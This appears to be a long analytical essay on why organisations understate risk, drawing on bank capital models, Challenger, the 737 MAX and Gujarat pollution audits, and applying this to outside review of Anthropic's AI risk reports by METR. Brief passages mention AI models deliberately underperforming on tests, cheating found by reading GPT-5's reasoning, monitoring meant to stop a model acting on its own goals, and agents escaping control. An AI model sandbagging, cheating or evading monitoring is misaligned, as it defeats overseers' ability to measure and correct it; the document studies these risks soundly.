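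Supervisors had approved all of these models. They examined the models one at a time, which left less data for each judgement, and they didn't see the interest rates. Banks also did not cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, because supervisors would have noticed a cut. The understatement was concentrated in new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

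American regulators collect risk estimates from several banks that share one large loan, which allows a different comparison. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Their working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. It measures how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the banks reporting on that loan. The lowest bank was on average 25% below the median, and the highest was 69% above it. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the difference in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change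 the capital requirement for a typical loan by around a third.

Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other rather than with defaults, so their results do not show which estimates were right. A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and also sincerely give low estimates. To check whether this explained the pattern, they followed the same bank over time and found that its estimates still fell when its capital did. In a test that used only eight banks, the estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as one would expect if they set rates using information that they left out of their reports.

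The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues expected more understatement for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expected more for risky borrowers, because a bank needs a larger cut there to save the same amount. Both teams found the pattern they expected. The results may be compatible, since Behn and colleagues mainly measured proportional differences and Plosser and Santos measured differences in percentage points, but the pattern across borrowers is weaker evidence of motive than either paper implies. Both studies also found a link between scarce capital and low estimates, which doesn't depend on the shape of the capital formula.

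### Back-testing and trading losses

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A supervisor can check this estimate within months by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its reported value at risk. This check, called back-testing, dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that drafts international banking rules. Under the original system, a bank's capital requirement was its value at risk times a multiplier, which rose if the bank had too many exceptions in the previous year.

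*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied how banks behaved under this system. The table compares the multipliers listed there with those in the Basel Committee's newer rules. The newer rules use a different measure of loss, so only the increases are comparable.

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier in the period studied | Newer multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
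| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow or amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow or amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow or amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow or amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow or amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Even with daily data, the test often misclassifies models. Assuming 250 independent trading days in a year, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions, which would require an honest bank to hold extra capital. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed the limit on two days in a hundred instead of one, has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee acknowledges that both accurate and inaccurate models can produce results in the amber zone.

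The penalty is also modest. A bank that should report a value at risk of $100 million needs $300 million of capital in the green zone. If it reports $50 million and ends up in the red zone, it needs 4 × $50 million, or $200 million, so it still saves a third. It would also face closer scrutiny and have to pay to repair its model, but only later. Begley and colleagues argue that this delay makes understatement attractive, because a bank short of capital today may be able to raise it more cheaply by the time a penalty arrives. In the earlier inequality, back-testing raises the chance of detection, but the gain from understatement is largest when the bank is short of capital.

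The main sample has 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but the rate varied widely, from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The banks overstated their trading risk in calm years and badly understated it in the crisis.

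Market turmoil explains some of this, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter, an increase of about twice the average number. Taking more risk would not by itself produce this result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred.

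A bank's model might have deteriorated at the same time as its capital. To separate bad luck from motive, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid another exception, whereas one that has just crossed into yellow has already received much of the penalty. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. The comparison assumes that models are about equally good on both sides, which is plausible but not certain, since the yellow-zone banks got there by having more exceptions.

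Regulators have since restricted internal models. Reforms agreed in 2017 raised the minimum default probability that a bank may use and specified more closely how banks must estimate their inputs. They also introduced an "output floor", which will eventually stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The European Central Bank began a review of internal models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations. For trading, the Basel Committee requires a risk unit independent of the traders to back-test models for individual trading desks as well as for the whole bank. Behn and colleagues doubt that handing the models to supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too. Unlike the other measures, the floors limit what a bank can gain from a low estimate, whether or not anyone can show that the estimate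 is wrong.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

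Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th mission. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% if the risk per flight was one in 100, and 0.025% if it was one in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. NASA later estimated that the risk of the early flights had been roughly one in ten, so the engineers had probably been too optimistic as well.

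Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines give some support to both. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of failure at one in 300, while NASA management, to whom they reported, put it at one in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at one in 10,000. They were at least as close to the hardware as the Marshall engineers, so distance from it can't explain their much lower figure. Their employer's interest or ordinary confidence in their own work might explain it.

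In his 1988 memoir, Feynman described a NASA document that calculated the figure of one in 100,000 from the failure probabilities of individual engine parts. Some of those probabilities were as low as one in ten million, which nobody could have estimated from the available tests. He concluded that the numbers for the parts had been chosen to add up to the desired total. If he was right, the calculation made the figure look better supported without adding any information.

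The decision to launch is better evidence of the effect of incentives than the risk estimates are. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching because the cold might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Thiokol's managers at first supported the engineers, then reversed the recommendation. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". The managers had heard the engineers' evidence, so distance from the engineers doesn't explain the reversal. Senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the objection, and the commission also blamed a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers.

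In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had together come to treat damage to the seals as normal, because earlier flights had returned safely despite it. She disputes the view that managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. Feynman criticised the use of earlier safe flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three, although the design allowed no burning.

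We can't tell from the Shuttle case how much of the gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates came from incentives. The managers had more to gain from a low figure, but they were also further from the evidence, and there was no comparison group for which only one of these was true. The German loan data allow a better comparison because the same banks made estimates with and without a financial stake in the answer.

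### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Aircraft makers assess such software by how severe the effects of a failure would be, and the severity category determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", for which American guidance allows a probability of about one in 100,000 per flight-hour. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is one in a billion, which is 10,000 times stricter. The category also affected how much further analysis Boeing had to do.

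The lower category depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a 2019 report. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor fault that might trigger the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that the fault would set off. The crews of both aircraft faced these warnings and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

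In 2016, during development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that the software would work at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. Flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about it, but key certification engineers at the agency said they did not.

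The FAA did not review all of this work itself. It has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its documents, which were fragmented and therefore harder to review. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

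In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

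In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though the deception concerned pilot training and not the hazard category. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. None of the investigations proved that anyone chose the category "major" to save money, and the assumption about pilots' reactions followed accepted industry practice. There is stronger evidence that commercial pressure discouraged Boeing from revisiting the assumption and from passing on information that contradicted it.

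### What carries over to AI

AI developers have the same basic incentive to understate risk as the German banks, with fewer restraints. The banks used approved models, estimated a precisely defined quantity and had years of data on past defaults, yet they still reported estimates that were too low. A developer estimating how many groups might attempt a biological attack has much more freedom to choose a low number. The size of the understatement in banking can't be applied to AI, though. A bank's own records would contradict a default probability that was 30 times too low, whereas three defensible changes reduced the estimate 33-fold in the earlier AI example.

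In the trading data, the same banks that overstated risk in calm years understated it when capital was scarce. This suggests that a record of cautious estimates is weak evidence of how a company will behave under pressure. An AI developer would face comparable pressure when a high estimate would prevent a major release, or when the developer was short of money or behind its competitors.

The 737 MAX case is closest to AI in how the assessment was organised. Like Boeing's, an AI developer's conclusion depends on assumptions about people, such as how quickly its staff would notice misuse, and on tests that may leave out the conditions of a real failure. AI developers also change their products after assessing them, for example by giving a model new tools. But aviation regulators could compel Boeing to provide documents and ground its aircraft, and accident investigators could work out from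 recovered flight data what MCAS had done. If an AI model helped someone build a weapon, investigators might never learn how much the model had contributed.

The main difference is that banks have far more outcomes to check their estimates against. Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the model-based rules, about 6,000 of which ended in default. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes, and even years without one would be weak evidence that a low estimate was right. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence that a low estimate was wrong, but it would come too late to be a useful check.

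Some of the predictions behind an AI risk estimate can still be checked against outcomes. A developer might predict how often outsiders will get past its safeguards, or how much better its model will perform after users have experimented with it for a few months, and find out within the year. Shuttle engineers had similar evidence in the damaged seals, which they could inspect after each flight. Such checks would show whether a developer's forecasts tend to be too low, though they could not confirm its estimate of the risk of catastrophe itself. Plosser and Santos's method requires only several estimates of the same risk from companies with different amounts at stake, so it can be used without outcome data, but AI developers rarely publish estimates similar enough to compare.

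## Checking a developer's estimate

Outcomes can't confirm a developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk, so anyone checking it has to examine how the developer reached it. Verification means a check of this kind by someone other than the estimate's author. People use the word "review" for at least four such checks, which need different access and catch different errors.

| Check | What the checker works from | What the checker produces |
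|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the reasoning | The written risk report | A judgement on whether the argument supports the conclusion |
| Auditing the data | Test logs, survey answers, usage records | A finding on whether the reported facts are accurate and complete |
| Repeating the tests | The model itself | New test results |
| Making a fresh estimate | Any of the above, plus the checker's own risk model | A second estimate |

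In the earlier example, the company had a limit of 0.1 percentage points a year, and its analysts cut their estimate of the added risk of a biological attack from 1% to 0.03% by revising three inputs. Someone reviewing the reasoning might refuse to count competitors' models in the baseline and restore the original gain in success, but the estimate would rise only to 0.1%, which still meets the limit. An auditor with the analysts' drafts could see that all three revisions lowered the estimate. Repeating the tests would add little, because no test measures how many groups attempt an attack or how many of them trust a commercial chatbot. Someone making a fresh estimate without seeing the company's figures might well choose middling values, which give about 0.17%, and that would stop the release.

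### What each check can catch

A reviewer who has only the published report can still find gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic conceded versions of the blogger's objections at several points in its August 2026 report without changing its conclusions. A reviewer can also notice a missing scenario or a verdict that is more confident than the tests allow, but can't detect a false statement of fact or discover a fact that the developer doesn't know either.

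In August, Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its filters against help with biological weapons, and hadn't noticed. A blogger's summary of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic then gave a less favourable verdict on known chemical and biological weapons and applied it retroactively. A reviewer of the February report could have accepted every step of its argument without suspecting that the filters were missing.

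An audit of the data can find such errors. Anthropic did its own, using Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors. If one of the 378 exercise transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. An outside auditor could have read more of the exercise transcripts, or searched with a different company's model.

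An audit doesn't help if the records are accurate but the testers made too little effort. Repeating the tests can expose this, as when METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model. But the checker has to know what the original test was. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the developers' automatically graded biological question sets, because the developers published too little about their other biological tests to show what a score meant. These question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard to fix this. Developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision.

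A repeated test can also repeat the original mistake, for instance if the model deliberately underperforms for both testers. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it tried to rule this out by using an AI system to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI's word even for tests it ran itself.

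A fresh estimate is the broadest check, because the checker independently chooses the scenarios, the baseline and the outer links of the risk model. It also lets a checker apply one method to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might escape control. But a difference between the checker's figure and the developer's doesn't by itself show which is right. The two may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

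### Safety cases

Developers can make their reasoning easier to check by presenting it as a safety case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. British regulators require safety cases from the operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear sites, which puts the burden of proof on the operators rather than the regulators.

For an AI developer, the main claim might be that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals of its own. Three narrower claims might support it: the model lacks the necessary abilities, testing would have exposed such goals, and the developer's monitoring would stop the model from acting on them. The developer would attach test results to each claim and state its assumptions, such as how many employees can switch off the monitoring. A critic could then dispute a specific claim,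 and if a test later became saturated, everyone could see which claim had lost support.

The structure also shows how the claims combine. Suppose each of the three claims has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe, all three must be wrong for protection to fail, and the chance of that is 0.8% (0.2³). If safety requires all three, the chance of failure is 49% (1 − 0.8³). A reader of an ordinary narrative report may not notice which of these arguments the company is making.

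A clearly structured safety case can still be careless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case contained many errors and had missed the main dangers. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser had also approved the work without checking it properly. An AI developer whose models have caused no catastrophe so far could easily make the same assumption.

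### Knowledge that no single checker has

Even a reviewer with full access to a developer's files may be unable to check inputs that depend on government intelligence. In the invented example, an intelligence agency is better placed than the company to estimate how many groups are trying.

The company and the government could check such an estimate without sharing all their secrets. If 20% of attackers use the model and it gives them a gain of 0.3 percentage points, each attempt adds 0.06 points to the risk, so the company would exceed its limit of 0.1 points if there were more than about 1.7 attempts a year. It could publish that break-even number of attempts and ask the government only whether the true number is higher. This would stop the company from choosing a convenient number of attackers, but not from understating the model's abilities. The public would also have to trust an answer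 based on secret intelligence, and the government might not know of every group of attackers.

### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports several times before its two publications of November 2026. The first review covered a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its deployed models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR (2025) received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also received sample data from alignment assessments and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold for the fourth safety level. METR could therefore check parts of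 the argument against the underlying material, which an outside reader could not do.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but it wanted more analysis in some places. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR (2026) reached a similar view of its presentation of the evidence. For both reviews, METR also drew on its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete. METR (2026) published both reviews on March 12 with an appendix on how they differed, and said that it expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the revised version.

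METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February risk report that argued the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) considered the survey weak and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Even if all 16 respondents had given the same reassuring answer, a standard 95% confidence interval would allow for up to 17% of comparable staff to disagree. METR's updated review also describes the changes Anthropic planned to make to the section in response.

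These reviews improved the published arguments, but METR was mainly judging how well Anthropic had supported its conclusions. An estimate can be correct even if the report supports it poorly, so a criticism of the evidence doesn't show that the estimate was too low.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic turned to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that SecureBio had published a pilot review of the previous risk report and was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August edition. According to the pilot, an assessor would need all the non-public data behind the developer's determination, and answers to follow-up questions, before it could draw public conclusions about the risk. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's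 finding for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, cites these requirements and calls for the same kind of assessment after every major release. It argues that independent checks are particularly important for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment.

### The August claim and METR's November reports

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering February to July. The company again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had also become saturated. It acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

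A doubled pace is also Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the threshold is met if the company expects the pace to double. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

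METR published two documents about this on November 5. In one, its review of the August report, METR put the acceleration at 1.97 and considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. These findings are compatible because a company can reach an early-warning threshold before its models can cause the catastrophe that the threshold warns about.

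The other document was a new estimate, based on 11 weeks of work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, internal documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews. METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

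METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range than that interval because of doubts about what the index measures. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, lists reasons why the estimate might be too high: the index favours tasks with verifiable answers, causes other than AI may have helped, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

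METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or only most of it.

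Anthropic made several other statements about its pace in the same months, and they don't all cover the same models.

| Published in 2026 | Source | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | February to July | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Evidence at that model's release | At least 1.5 times |
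| Before November 5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Evidence without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Current and expected progress | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | The August report, up to July 15 | Threshold plausibly crossed |
| November 5 | METR's 11-week assessment | Progress up to October, including unreleased models | Index growth 1.9 times the earlier rate |
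| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Mainly expected models and overall pace | Threshold met |

The September figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict METR's higher estimate. METR explained that its estimate was above the one in the Haiku system card (the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model) because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At least one of them can't have been finished when Anthropic wrote its August report.

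The period of faster progress is so short that a few new models can noticeably change the result. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 12.75 points in nine months. That is 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. If a new model adds 6.25 points in the next three months, the total for the year is 19 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. Someone who stopped after nine months and someone who waited a full year would report different figures without either making a mistake.

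METR used Anthropic's benchmark scores for this estimate. This is a limited weakness, because the growth rate would be unaffected if weak elicitation lowered every model's score by the same amount. But if Anthropic became better at elicitation after October 2025, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing rather than from more capable models.

### What readers have to take on trust

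METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk and to disclose when they depended on redacted material. It conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. In its four-company assessment earlier in the year, by contrast, METR had said that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

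Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day of publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. His argument about helping other developers is reasonable for specific research methods, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors and critics, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

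Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and METR's own team disagreed about it. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair picture. The company withheld a small number of items as too sensitive even for METR, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers, who spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project. It had good reason to work with them, because it considered them the people at the company who knew most about measuring acceleration.

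The effect of the redactions is clearest in a dispute over the published scores. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump lowers the acceleration to about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were only the unredacted part of METR's case and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord can't examine that evidence, so the argument can't go further in public. A sceptic who gives no weight to unseen evidence will reach a lower estimate than METR's, whatever Anthropic intended by the redactions.

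Outsiders can check some of the rest. METR repeated its calculation using different statistical methods, using different benchmarks and leaving out some models, and nearly every version still gave a factor of about two. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies, which might mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced by it.

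Another approach is to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, treats progress as the result of more training compute and better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To double total progress from two units to four while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must contribute three units. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must speed up ninefold, the square of the threefold gain in methods. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then suggests about ten because easy discoveries run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

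Without the allowance for easy discoveries running out, the same calculation gives overall progress 1.2 times as fast for a twofold speed-up of researchers, 1.5 times for a fourfold one and 2.2 times for a twelvefold one. Public evidence doesn't settle which speed-up to use. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a more than twofold speed-up from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier survey as mostly capturing "vibes". It argued that companies should publish the model that connects such surveys to overall progress, or let third parties review it privately. METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak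 evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity doesn't measure a whole company's progress.

### Whether the disagreement shows an understatement

The difference between Anthropic's August claim and METR's findings does not by itself show that Anthropic deliberately understated the acceleration. The August claim was accurate, since 1.97 is below 2. The 11-week assessment covered later months and newer models, and its central estimate for the index was also slightly below 2. Applying the threshold requires judging what the company expects as well as what it observes, so two honest assessors could reach different conclusions.

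People with no stake in a low figure had also expected less acceleration. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both expectations were below the minimum of 1.5 that Anthropic gave in September. If motivated reasoning had been the main cause of the error, Anthropic's estimates would probably have been lower than those of independent researchers.

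McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood under its policy. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had expected progress to keep accelerating, so earlier in the year it had started the process that led to the assessment. A company determined to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to have invited METR in, though it might have preferred an outside report it could redact over an uncontrolled leak.

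A single comparison could not reveal a bias. If a developer and an assessor both made honest errors of similar size, the assessor's figure would be higher about half the time. Drafts in which Anthropic's staff privately put the acceleration above 2 in August would be much stronger evidence of deliberate understatement. So would a long series of comparisons in which the developer's figures were consistently lower than those of outside assessors, especially if the gap widened whenever a high figure would have delayed a release. Researchers found that kind of pattern in the German loan data, but they had data on thousands of defaults.

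## Outside assessors and the terms they work under

METR is not part of Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it, decided what it could see and removed much of its evidence before publication. A company with those powers can influence an outside assessor without asking for a lower risk estimate. An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who gives it access and who controls what it publishes.

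Economists working in India tested how pollution auditors behave once the factories they audit no longer choose or pay them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. As formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At that price, many auditors were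 presumably filing readings they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, picking the plants at random. In 2009 and 2010, these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

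Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, and the standard deviation measures how widely the back-check readings varied.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
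| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported readings that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules removed most of the false reports but not all, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

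Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The firms already knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

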